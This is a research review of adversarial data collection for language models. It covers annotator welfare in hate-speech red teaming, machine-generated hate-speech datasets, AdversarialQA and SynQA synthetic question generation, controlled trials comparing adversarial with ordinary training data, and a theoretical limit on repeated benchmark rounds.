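Vidgen and colleagues kept the team small partly to protect its members' welfare. They followed published guidance on monitoring annotators' wellbeing and supervised their visits to hateful websites. Among the team's members, 55% had themselves been targets of online abuse. From round 3, annotators had to read real hate to find ideas for more realistic attacks, which increased their exposure. Vidgen and colleagues don't report how the work affected the annotators.

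Writing abuse may harm people differently from reading it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about red teaming, the deliberate probing of a system for failures. Content moderators mostly look at harmful material, whereas red-teamers play someone who wants to produce it, for example by adopting white supremacists' coded language. Acting against one's own values can cause moral injury, meaning lasting guilt or shame, and some red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators did similar writing.

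Some of this evidence is indirect. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual character, although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. These findings make harm plausible but don't show how common it is. Red-teamers in a study by the AI company Anthropic, however, felt positive about their tasks.

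*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends limiting annotators' daily exposure, letting them opt out, offering mental health resources and sharing difficult tasks across a team. Limiting exposure raises the cost of each sentence because a project needs to train more people.

*HateBuffer* (2025) describes a system that modifies hateful comments before moderators see them. Moderators said it gave them time to prepare, but they also rated the comments as less severe. Using such a tool to protect people who check hate speech data could therefore distort validation when a label depends on the exact wording. It also does little for the writers, who have to think of the abuse themselves.

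### Hate speech written by language models

Having language models write the hateful text would spare people much of this work, but in 2023 the results were mixed even for minimal edits. Sen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's edits were the best of three automatic methods but less useful for training than human ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 42% of ChatGPT's hate speech edits had failed to flip the label. The team had trained on such edits as if every label were correct, so human checking might have narrowed the gap between ChatGPT's edits and human ones.

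In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated whole entries on a much larger scale. They gave eight language models 2,285 character descriptions, more than half of them inferred from hateful posts on the forum 4chan, and asked for each character's private views of 34 groups. This produced 791,283 usable samples for about $120 in fees and 40 hours of GPU time, excluding labelling. Safety training reduced the usable output of some models. Claude 3 Haiku gave usable answers to 12% of requests, compared with 99% for Llama 3.1 8B.

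Six models then voted on whether each sample was hateful. The majority view of three people matched the models' vote on 87% of the 400 samples checked. In the full collection, 14% of samples counted as hateful, and Zhang and colleagues selected a balanced training set of 67,452 samples.

They used this set to train further a RoBERTa classifier that had already learned from Vidgen and colleagues' data. Its average F1 on four benchmarks rose from 75.2 to 77.3:

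| Benchmark | Who wrote the text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBenchSet | Language models | 79.4 | 87.8 |
| HateXplain | People | 72.4 | 69.2 |
| Davidson | People | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | People | 66.7 | 70.8 |

All of the average gain comes from the machine-written benchmark. The average on the three human-written benchmarks was 73.8 both before and after. Better detection of machine-written hate is still useful. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the machine-written benchmark, built from the output of six language models, and found that detectors did worse on text from newer models.

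Generated data has a clearer advantage when the subject of the hate changes. Zhang and colleagues produced 540 samples about six newer topics, including vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and used them to update the same classifier. Its F1 on a benchmark covering those topics rose from 63.2 to 69.9. Each of Vidgen and colleagues' rounds took about a month.

Zhang and colleagues say their data doesn't replace human-written benchmarks. They tested their classifiers only on fixed datasets, so it is unknown whether the generated samples would make a classifier harder for people to fool, as the human-written attacks did.

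## AdversarialQA and the multiplication of 30,000 human questions by machine

A program can learn to imitate human attacks and then write far more of them than a research team could afford to buy. The best-known test of this idea in extractive question answering built on *Beat the AI*, in which Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers for 36,000 questions that had fooled a model. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) used the 30,000 training questions from that set to generate hundreds of thousands more. New human attackers fooled a model trained with the generated questions about half as often as one trained without them.

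### The human questions

The passages came from SQuAD, a large collection of ordinary questions about Wikipedia articles. A worker wrote a question about a passage, highlighted the answer and kept trying until the model gave a different answer. Bartolo and colleagues ran this procedure against BERT, RoBERTa and the older BiDAF (2017), all trained on SQuAD. They collected 12,000 successful questions against each model, 10,000 for training and 2,000 for development and testing. The three sets together are called AdversarialQA.

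Two answers can differ slightly and both be right, so the comparison used a version of F1 based on shared words. Let P be the share of the model's words that appear in the human answer, and R the share of the human answer's words that appear in the model's:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the person highlights "New York" and the model marks "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 80%. An F1 above 40% counted as a win for the model. The average F1 over a test set measures how well a model answers questions.

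The rule counts some wrong answers as correct. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) later attacked a model under it in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. When they asked what a film producer was working on, the model gave the title of a film when the right answer was a sequel to it, and the platform marked it correct because the two answers shared enough words. In 10 of their 100 questions, the platform credited the model with an answer they considered wrong, mostly because of this rule. AdversarialQA presumably lost some good attacks in the same way.

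| Target model | Attempts that beat the model | Mean time per task | Questions another person could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 552 seconds | 88.0% |
| BERT | 47.1% | 722 seconds | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 686 seconds | 82.6% |

Workers were paid $2.00 per task of up to five successful questions, whichever model they faced. Because the other two models were harder to beat than BiDAF, workers earned about $10 an hour against them, compared with about $13 against BiDAF. The whole project cost about $27,000, or $0.75 per question, including training workers and checking their work.

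The price was low partly because the checking was light. Bartolo and colleagues reviewed a sample of each worker's questions and discarded all the work of anyone who fell below 80%. They tested whether other people could answer the questions only for the development and test sets, where a question passed if at least one of three people gave a matching answer. About one in seven still failed. Some of those were valid questions that were hard, but the 30,000 training questions never went through this test and probably contain a similar share of doubtful ones.

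### How quickly the questions age

Bartolo and colleagues tested whether attacks on a weak model lose their value once a stronger one is available. They trained RoBERTa on separate sets of 10,000 questions, changing only which model the questions had been written to beat. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores on two test sets.

| RoBERTa's training questions | Questions that beat RoBERTa | Ordinary SQuAD questions |
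|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 22.1 | 82.8 |
| Attacks on BiDAF | 39.9 | 80.0 |
| Attacks on BERT | 38.8 | 75.1 |
| Attacks on RoBERTa | 41.0 | 72.1 |

Training RoBERTa on attacks written against it raised its score on the hard questions by 18.9 points. Training it on attacks written against BiDAF, an older model, raised the score by 17.8 points, about 94% as much. The BiDAF attacks were also quicker to write and lowered RoBERTa's performance on ordinary questions less.

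Fresh attacks have a larger advantage in the mixed training that developers would normally use. RoBERTa scored 26.7 after training on SQuAD alone, 42.4 after training on all of SQuAD plus the BiDAF attacks, and 45.9 when attacks written against RoBERTa replaced the BiDAF ones. The older attacks therefore gave about 82% of the gain from the fresh ones. With SQuAD included, the three attack sets no longer lowered performance on ordinary questions.

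This agrees with Wallace and colleagues' finding that attacks on RoBERTa helped ALBERT, and it covers a bigger difference between models, though the gap is still only two years. In the reverse case, BiDAF learned almost nothing from attacks of any kind. A model seems to need a certain level of ability before adversarial training can help it.

The questions lose their usefulness faster as a test. After training on SQuAD and all three sets of attacks, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the questions aimed at BiDAF, where people scored 78.5, so there was little room to measure further improvement. On the questions aimed at RoBERTa, it scored 52.7 and people scored 73.7. Adversarial questions of this general kind were still of some use as a test in 2024, when *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported substantially lower scores on two adversarial versions of SQuAD, one of them from Dynabench, than on SQuAD itself.

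Newer models may look better on such tests than they are because they have already seen the passages in training. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, replaced the Wikipedia passages in six question sets, including the attacks on RoBERTa, with later revisions by Wikipedia's editors. Models generally did worse the more a passage differed from the text they had trained on, even though the passage still contained the answer. People's accuracy did not consistently fall.

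### How the program writes a question

The human attackers had covered only about 2,600 of the 18,891 passages in SQuAD's training set. A program could write questions about the rest without further human labour. The 2021 team behind the SynQA model built one in four stages.

The passages came only from SQuAD at first. A RoBERTa model scored every stretch of text in a passage by how likely a person would be to choose it as an answer. Attackers often choose phrases that are longer and less obvious than the names and dates that simpler, standard software finds. On a set of test passages, the model found 44% of the answers that people had chosen, compared with 30% for the standard software.

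Next, the researchers gave BART, a text-generating model, the passage with one answer marked, and it wrote a question to fit. They had trained it on the 30,000 attacks and 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions. Including the ordinary questions helped it write valid ones. When the researchers read 30 questions from each version of the generator, 28 were valid for the version trained on the mixture and 23 for the one trained on attacks alone. Most of the faulty questions were grammatical but didn't match the marked answer.

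Choosing the answer before the question gives every synthetic attack a label, which random edits to a human sentence cannot guarantee. The label is wrong when the chosen answer does not answer the generated question, so the last stage has to catch these cases.

The usual filter gives each question to a trained answering model and discards it if the model's answer differs from the intended one. A mismatch can mean that the question is faulty, or that it is sound and the model got it wrong. The filter is sensible for ordinary questions, but when the goal is to produce attacks, it would also remove the sound questions that fool the model, which are the ones the researchers wanted.

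Their solution was to consult six answering models, which differed only in the random choices made during training:

- If at least five of the six gave the intended answer, the question stayed as it was.
- Otherwise, if at least two agreed with each other, their answer became the new label.
- If no two agreed, the question was discarded.

One passage says that Derek Jacobi re-introduced the Master, a character in the television series *Doctor Who*, in a 2007 episode and that John Simm took over the role during the same story. The selector marked "Derek Jacobi" as the answer. A generator trained only on SQuAD produced "Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode 'Utopia'?", which nearly repeats the passage and has two defensible answers. A generator trained on all the attacks produced "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?", which requires the reader to put events in order.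 The one trained on the mixture produced "Who re-introduced the character of the Master?"

Suppose four of the six models answer the comparison question with "Derek Jacobi" and two wrongly answer "John Simm". A filter that requires unanimity would discard a good question. The new rule keeps it, with the right label if the majority answer is used. But if four models had chosen Simm, the question would get the wrong label and the next model would be trained on the mistake. Another version of the generator asked "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?", which the passage can't answer because Simm played the Master. The six models might all give different answers, in which case the question would be discarded, or two might happen to give the same wrong name.

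The weakness of using agreement in place of human checkers is that six copies of one model design are likely to share some blind spots. A question that exploits a shared blind spot is both the most valuable kind and the most likely to get a false label. The researchers did not measure how often relabelling introduced errors.

It still helped on average. The table shows F1 scores for models trained only on synthetic questions and tested on the questions that RoBERTa got wrong.

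| Treatment of the synthetic questions | Questions left | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 566,730 | 32.8 |
| Keep only if all six models give the intended answer | 250,188 | 40.3 |
| Keep or relabel by agreement | 528,694 | 44.6 |

Relabelling did better than the strict filter partly because it left twice as many questions. With 15,000 questions each, relabelling scored 33.0 and the strict filter 31.0, though the strict filter was slightly ahead on the questions that BiDAF had answered wrongly.

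### Scores on fixed tests

The final model, SynQA, was trained first on 314,811 synthetic questions about SQuAD passages and then on the human questions from SQuAD and AdversarialQA. For a second version, the first stage also included 1.5 million synthetic questions about other Wikipedia passages. All four models in the table are versions of RoBERTa.

| Training data | Attacks on BiDAF (F1) | Attacks on BERT (F1) | Attacks on RoBERTa (F1) | Fooled by new attackers |
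|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, plus 314,811 synthetic questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same, plus 1.5 million more | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The SynQA researchers report gains of 2.3, 4.1 and 4.9 points over the model trained on human questions, using the better of the two synthetic versions on each test set. The smaller version alone gained 2.1, 3.5 and 4.9 points. Synthetic training also improved scores on nine of twelve other question answering datasets, so the model had learned more than the quirks of AdversarialQA.

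ELECTRA, a better starting model, scored 76.5, 68.1 and 58.0 on the three test sets when trained on the human questions alone, almost the same as SynQA. Adding the synthetic questions raised its scores to 76.9, 70.3 and 61.0, so the two improvements could be combined. The ELECTRA scores come from single training runs, whereas the RoBERTa scores are averages of six.

Synthetic questions could not replace the human ones. Training on the best all-synthetic set gave lower scores than training on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, by 2.2 points on the questions written to fool BiDAF, 6.6 on those for BERT and 8.3 on those for RoBERTa, which were the hardest. Even this comparison overstates what machines can do alone, because the selector, the generator and the six voting models all learned from questions written by people.

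### A trial with new attackers

A fixed test can't show whether people would find new ways to fool a model, so the researchers had crowdworkers try to fool all four models. They randomly assigned each worker to one model without saying which. Workers earned $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 if the question fooled the model and passed an expert's check. Each wrote between 5 and 50 questions. To stop the most prolific workers from dominating the result, the researchers calculated each worker's fooling rate and averaged the rates.

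The average was 17.6% for the model trained on human questions and 8.8% for SynQA, with between 30 and 40 people attacking each model. Pooling all the questions instead gives rates of 15.5% and 6.7%. That difference is about three times the margin of error for independent questions. Questions by the same person aren't independent, but chance is still unlikely to explain all of the difference.

Fixed tests would have predicted this result poorly. Adding AdversarialQA to SQuAD raised the score on attacks against RoBERTa by 27 points but lowered the live fooling rate only from 20.7% to 17.6%. Adding the synthetic questions then raised the score by another 5 points and halved the live fooling rate. This is possibly because the AdversarialQA test questions were collected in the same effort as the training questions, so a model can score higher on them by learning patterns specific to that collection.

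The rates also depend heavily on the rules. In *Beat the AI*, 44.0% of attempts beat a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD, while in the trial only 20.7% of attempts beat the same kind of model. Workers in *Beat the AI* had to keep trying until they won, and the 44.0% includes questions not yet validated. Figures within the trial can be compared with each other, but not with those from other collections.

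SynQA's success made further human attacks much slower and more expensive to collect. Writers took about 96 seconds per question against the model trained on human data and 113 seconds against SynQA. Dividing these times by the pooled fooling rates gives about 10 minutes of writing per validated attack against the first model and 28 minutes against SynQA. Pay per validated attack rises from about $1.80 to $3.50, excluding the expert's time.

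### Practised attackers

The 8.8% figure comes from crowdworkers who had little time to study the model. In a 2022 competition, more determined teams each submitted 100 questions against a fixed model, which Romero Diaz and colleagues identify as the one from the 2021 paper. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, came first by fooling it 62% of the time, though the organisers had not yet validated that figure.

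They mostly worked systematically, listing the kinds of language and reasoning that might cause trouble, trying them out and keeping the best. One method that worked was to plant a distraction. A passage said that a radio show had moved to one theatre in 1934 and to another on June 13, 1936. The team asked "Which venue hosted the Opry on June 13, 1935?" and the model chose the second theatre, apparently because the day and month matched.

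The team spent 5 to 10 minutes on each passage, with up to about ten people working on a question together. They also skipped unpromising passages, which the crowdworkers had less reason to do. The sevenfold gap between 8.8% and 62% therefore reflects more than the linguists' skill. The higher rate still shows that training on synthetic questions had left large weaknesses, which the crowdworkers' low fooling rate had not revealed.

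Practice seems to matter as much as training. Romero Diaz and colleagues, three specialists in linguistics and language technology, fooled the model with 45 of their 100 questions before verification. In solo sessions, the success rate rose from zero in the first to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. A success took about 26 minutes for one person working alone and 46 minutes of combined working time for a pair. Kovatchev and colleagues found larger groups more successful, but they did not count hours this way.

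Expert writers may not be able to keep supplying adversarial questions for long. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) reports that large language models are harder for question writers to stump, partly because the models contain more knowledge and partly because it is harder to see how they work.

### Why more questions did not help

With 1.5 million more synthetic questions, the live fooling rate was 12.3% instead of 8.8%, but this is weak evidence that the extra questions did harm. The pooled rates were 9.2% and 6.7%, and the margin of error on that difference is about as large as the difference itself, even before accounting for some people having written many of the questions. Each rate also comes from a single training run, and the two versions were nearly equal on the fixed tests. The safer conclusion is that almost five times as many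 additional questions brought no visible benefit against human attackers.

A likely explanation is that the extra questions added new subjects but no new kinds of attack, since the same generator wrote them after learning from the same 40,000 human questions. The larger model will be about as unprepared as the smaller one for a question unlike any of those. The passages may also have mattered, because the trial used SQuAD passages and most of the extra questions were about other articles.

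The SynQA researchers tried 13 settings for how the generator chose its words. Some produced more varied wording, but the choice of setting had little effect on the trained model. The variety in the human attackers' questions used to train the generator helped more. With the same answers and the same number of synthetic questions, the trained model scored an F1 of 22.3 on the attacks against RoBERTa when the generator had learned from ordinary questions, and 33.3 when the generator had learned from AdversarialQA.

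Adding more human questions also eventually brings little improvement. RoBERTa's scores began to level off after 5,000 to 6,000 human attacks, and going from 8,000 to 10,000 added only half a point. At *Beat the AI* prices, those last 2,000 questions would have cost about $1,500. The synthetic gain of several points looks cheap compared with buying more attacks on the same three old models, though attacks on SynQA itself might have improved the model more.

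Variety plays a similar role in later work on synthetic data, as long as enough examples remain. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) generated arithmetic word problems from between 0.1% and 10% of a human collection and trained a small Llama model on them. The model tended to do better when the synthetic problems were more diverse. But *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that a strict filter for variety could leave too little to learn from. In one subject, education, it left only 197 training examples, and a looser filter solved the problem. Quantity therefore matters when there are too few examples, but SynQA probably had enough with its first 314,811 questions.

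The researchers suggest that synthetic questions could shorten the training loop, since each round would need fewer human attacks to produce a better model. They also suggest showing generated questions to human writers for inspiration. A round might start with very few attacks, since the 820 questions written against SynQA in their own trial yielded about 55 validated ones.

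## Whether adversarial data is worth its price: two controlled experiments

Kiela and colleagues hoped that each round of attacks would train a stronger model and start a "virtuous cycle". The collections described so far don't show whether training on cheaper, ordinary examples would have worked as well on text that nobody wrote to fool a model. Comparing an adversarial dataset with an older ordinary one can't answer this, because the two usually also differ in their passages, writers and instructions.

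Two controlled experiments reached different results. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, found that training on adversarial questions usually improved performance on other adversarial tests but reduced it on non-adversarial ones. Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round of attacks was too few, and found that adversarial data outperformed non-adversarial data after 20 rounds.

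### A randomised trial of question writers

Kaushik and colleagues took 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool BERT, one wrote questions to fool ELECTRA, and one wrote ordinary questions with no model. All three groups saw the same passages and earned the same base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000. Of the 984 people who took part, 741 wrote questions, and each group produced about 50,000 questions.

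The researchers then built training sets of equal size. For each passage, they counted how many of the five adversarial questions had fooled the model. If two had, the passage contributed two questions to each of these sets:

- **Fooling questions:** the two that fooled the model.
- **Random questions:** two drawn at random from the same five, whether or not they had fooled it.
- **Ordinary questions:** two drawn at random from the five that the group without a model had written about the passage.

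Comparing random with ordinary questions shows the effect of having writers try to fool a model, while comparing fooling with random questions shows the effect of keeping only the attempts that succeeded. Each training set built around BERT had 11,330 questions, and each one built around ELECTRA had 14,556.

Questions that fooled BERT cost more than ordinary ones. Of the 50,000 questions written to fool it, about 13,600 succeeded, including those reserved for testing. Dividing these writers' base pay and bonuses by 13,600 gives roughly $0.70 per fooling question, compared with $0.15 for an ordinary one. Comparing the two kinds at equal cost rather than in equal numbers would therefore have favoured ordinary questions even more.

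### Better on attacks, worse on most other questions

On the AdversarialQA questions that had fooled RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled a model scored 21.9% and one trained on ordinary questions scored 12.8%, a gain of 9.1 points. These are exact-match scores, which count an answer only if the model marks the same span as the person. RoBERTa also gained about 10 points on the questions aimed at BERT and 6 on those aimed at BiDAF. ELECTRA did no better on these tests after training on questions written to fool it.

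Gains on adversarial tests are hard to interpret because scores depend partly on which model the writers faced. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that such tests disproportionately lower the scores of the model used to collect them.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested their models on twelve outside question answering datasets, covering subjects such as news, trivia and biomedicine. The table shows the average exact-match score across all twelve for models trained on the sets built around BERT.

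| Model trained | Fooling questions | Random questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Every model had its best average when trained on ordinary questions. Most of the loss from adversarial questions came from keeping only those that had fooled the model they were written against. RoBERTa's average fell 1.3 points when it was trained on questions written to fool BERT, and another 4.6 when the researchers kept only the questions that had fooled BERT. The losses were smaller with questions written to fool ELECTRA, which is slightly stronger than BERT. RoBERTa averaged 45.0 with a random sample of these questions and 43.4 with only those that had fooled ELECTRA, compared with 45.6 for ordinary questions.

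The clearest exception was DROP, a dataset that requires numerical reasoning. RoBERTa scored 34.1 on it after training on fooling questions and 24.4 after training on ordinary ones. But the people who wrote DROP's questions also worked against a model, so DROP is arguably another adversarial test.

Developers would normally add attacks to the data they already have. Trained on the 23,100 existing questions that the researchers had used to train the target models, RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the outside datasets. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered this to 42.2, while adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it to 47.7. Adding the questions that had fooled ELECTRA raised the average to 48.3, but adding the matching ordinary questions raised it to 49.9.

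### Why fooling questions made poor training data

One likely reason is that workers stopped asking questions the model could answer. Among the 1,130 development questions from each set, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 159, while those beginning with "what" rose from 416 to 587. A model trained only on questions that fooled BERT gets less practice with dates and names, which other datasets often ask about.

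Some questions were also awkwardly worded. A typical ordinary question was "Which company released the album 'The Dark Side of the Moon'?" A question that fooled BERT began "Not only did One Way or Another chart on Billboard Hot 100" and then asked which second chart the song had entered.

Wrong labels may be just as important. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked questions were faulty. Suppose 8 of every 100 answers the writers gave were wrong, and BERT disagreed with all 8. About 27 of every 100 questions fooled BERT, so wrong answers would make up 8% of the random set but about 30% of the fooling set. The true error rate is unknown, but some of the harm that Kaushik and colleagues measured may have come from light validation rather than from adversarial writing itself.

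The result seems to conflict with *Adversarial NLI*, where attacks made better training data than unverified examples. But Nie and colleagues had verified those attacks and measured the benefit on other attacks.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues base their reply on the idea that later rounds correct the narrowness of early ones. If each retraining pushes writers towards new tricks, the attacks should eventually cover most of what the task requires.

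To make 20 rounds feasible, the researchers used only ten passages, taken from old books on subjects such as yellow fever and Napoleon's battles. Workers wrote hypotheses that either followed from a passage or didn't. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, and all three sets went through the same validation, so wrong labels are a less likely explanation for any difference between the groups than in Kaushik and colleagues' study.

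For testing, three of the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 examples about the same ten passages, without a model in the loop. Crowdworkers labelled each example 15 times, and the researchers removed 21 examples on which nine or fewer workers chose the intended label. New crowdworkers then agreed with the labels on the remaining examples 93.2% of the time.

After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary hypotheses was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off while the others kept improving. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against the updated model scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model scored about 79%. The model trained on attacks against the fixed model scored in between, and all the differences were statistically significant.

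An adversarial example costs twice as much as an ordinary one, so a fair comparison would allow twice as many ordinary examples. Wallace and colleagues argue that the adversarial data was still better value, because extra ordinary examples brought so little improvement by then. For a project that can afford only a few rounds, their results favour ordinary data.

### Did the attacks become more varied?

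Wallace and colleagues compared samples of equal size from the three groups:

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the nearest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Mean length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model shown only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
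| Hypotheses copying most words from the passage that do follow from it | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The last two rows measure artefacts, patterns that let a model guess the label without comparing the two texts. The first artefact is a clue to the label in the hypothesis alone, which Nie and colleagues also found in ANLI. The second is copying from the passage. If most hypotheses that reuse the passage's words follow from it, a model can learn to guess the label by counting shared words.

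The hypotheses aimed at the updated model did best on most of these measures, but the differences were modest. They were also about 20% longer than the ordinary hypotheses, which may explain some of their extra vocabulary. Attacks on the fixed model were slightly more alike than ordinary hypotheses, which suggests that having a target isn't enough to produce variety if the target never changes.

The artefact comparison should also account for label balance. The more common label made up 58.5% of the ordinary hypotheses and 54.6% of those aimed at the updated model, so always guessing it would score higher on the ordinary ones. The model shown only the hypothesis beat that guess by about 17 points on ordinary data and 15 on the attacks. After this adjustment, most of the apparent reduction in hypothesis artefacts disappears.

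### Good coverage of a small area

Training and testing used the same ten passages, and the models had trained on roughly 700 hypotheses about each. The experiment shows that attacks eventually cover the possible inferences about a familiar passage better than ordinary hypotheses do, but not that a model trained on attacks will do better on a new passage.

Wallace and colleagues checked this on two outside tests: HANS, which tests whether models rely on shared words, and a part of MultiNLI with genres absent from its training data. Models trained on each of the three kinds of data reached about the same accuracy as the starting model, which had seen none of the new hypotheses. After 20 rounds, the attacks had brought no measurable benefit outside the ten passages.

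The test within the ten passages may also have favoured the attacks somewhat. The researchers wrote 680 of the 1,000 examples themselves and intended the set to be challenging, although they had no model to beat. They found the same trend on examples held back from the three collections, but two of those collections were adversarial. The advantage was also smaller with a different model, ALBERT, which made about 16% fewer errors after training on the attacks than after training on ordinary hypotheses.

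The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues found that one round of attacks did not help on outside datasets, and Wallace and colleagues found the same after 20 rounds. Whether 20 rounds over many passages would produce a more robust model in general remains untested.

Testing it at the same density would be expensive. Wallace and colleagues collected 1,100 hypotheses per passage in each group. At that rate, Kaushik and colleagues' 10,000 passages would need 11 million hypotheses, which would cost about $11 million at the early ANLI price of $1.00 per example. A cheaper experiment could use more passages with fewer hypotheses for each, but it isn't known how many each passage needs before attacks work better than ordinary data.

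### A third comparison with the opposite result

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) mainly studied software that suggests questions to crowdworkers. Their baseline groups wrote without this help, so they provide another comparison of ordinary and adversarial writing. The researchers assigned workers at random, collected 2,000 validated questions in each group, and trained an ELECTRA model on each set.

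On the same twelve outside datasets that Kaushik and colleagues had used, the model trained on adversarial questions averaged an F1 of 58.8, compared with 52.0 for the one trained on ordinary questions. It was ahead on all twelve, though by only 0.1 points on SQuAD. More than half of the total gain came from three datasets:

| Outside dataset | Ordinary questions (F1) | Adversarial questions (F1) |
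|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 16.5 | 36.6 |
| DROP | 28.1 | 43.4 |
| TextbookQA | 31.3 | 41.1 |
| Average of the other nine | 60.9 | 65.0 |

Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set narrowed the advantage of adversarial data from 6.8 points to 4.0 (an average of 60.1 versus 56.1).

Only the improvement on DROP agrees with Kaushik and colleagues, whose RoBERTa models did worse on SearchQA and TextbookQA after adversarial training. The result also differs from the early rounds of Wallace and colleagues' experiment, where ordinary data was ahead after four rounds had produced 2,200 hypotheses, about as many examples as Bartolo and colleagues used.

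### Differences in design that could explain the conflict

Only 1.86% of Bartolo and colleagues' adversarial questions fooled the target model and passed validation, or about 37 in a set of 2,000. Their adversarial set therefore resembles the random questions in Kaushik and colleagues' earlier study much more than the fooling questions, which did the most harm there. This difference explains only part of the conflict between the two studies, because the random questions still did slightly worse than ordinary ones.

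Differences in validation could explain some of the rest. Three people checked every question in Bartolo and colleagues' study, while about four fifths went unchecked in Kaushik and colleagues' study. If people trying to fool a model make more mistakes than other writers, light checking would put even the random adversarial questions at a disadvantage.

Bartolo and colleagues' writers also faced a much stronger target, an ELECTRA model trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and synthetic questions, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' targets were trained on 23,100 questions. Writers may have to try more kinds of question to beat a strong model, since a few repeated tricks can be enough against a weak one. RoBERTa's losses were smaller with questions aimed at ELECTRA, which fits this explanation, but the comparison covers only one pair of targets.

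The choice of passages may also matter. Bartolo and colleagues used passages of 100 to 600 tokens, which allow questions that combine distant facts. Kaushik and colleagues used the first 100 words of an article, where many of the available questions concern names and dates.

Bartolo and colleagues' results could differ from Wallace and colleagues' because their models started with different amounts of training. Wallace and colleagues' model had already learned NLI from three large datasets before it saw thousands of hypotheses about ten passages. Bartolo and colleagues' ELECTRA model learned question answering from only 2,000 examples spread over many passages, so it may have had more to gain from varied or difficult questions.

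Chance probably also contributed. Kaushik and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each result, while Bartolo and colleagues report a single score for each training set. SearchQA scores varied widely across the 20 settings Bartolo and colleagues tested, most of which gave workers some help from software. The ordinary baseline had the lowest SearchQA score of all 20, and the adversarial baseline had the highest of the 16 settings in which workers tried to beat a model. Without SearchQA, the adversarial baseline's average advantage falls from 6.8 points to 5.7, which is still substantial.

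The safest conclusion from the two question answering studies is that developers should keep valid questions that failed to fool the model. Training only on questions that fooled the model did worst in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, and the set that performed well for Bartolo and colleagues consisted almost entirely of questions that had failed to. Researchers would need to vary validation, target and passage length one at a time to separate their effects.

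### A theoretical limit on repeated rounds

Repeated rounds of adversarial data collection may also stop helping. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved that progress can stall after three rounds, even under the optimistic assumption that human attackers find every kind of case the current model gets wrong.

Let ε be the largest error rate a newly trained model has on its own training mixture, and suppose the initial data represents all the cases of interest. The first model, h₀, errs on at most a share ε of them. Its errors make up half of the next mixture. The next model, h₁, errs on at most ε of that mixture, so it can err on at most 2ε of the half made up of h₀'s errors. The two models therefore fail together on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases.

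The same reasoning for a third model, h₂, gives at most 3ε² for joint failures with h₀ and 6ε² for joint failures with h₁. A majority vote of the three is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong:

error of the majority vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If ε is 1%, the vote errs on at most 0.11% of cases. If ε is 10%, the bound is 11%, so improvement is not guaranteed.

Shirali and colleagues constructed cases in which the vote's error never falls below ε²/8, however many more rounds are added. As the mixture grows, each old group of errors makes up a smaller share of it, so a new model can fail on cases that earlier models had learned. A more complicated method that combines the results of several three-round sequences reduces the error to the order of ε³, but it needs nine rounds of human attacks.

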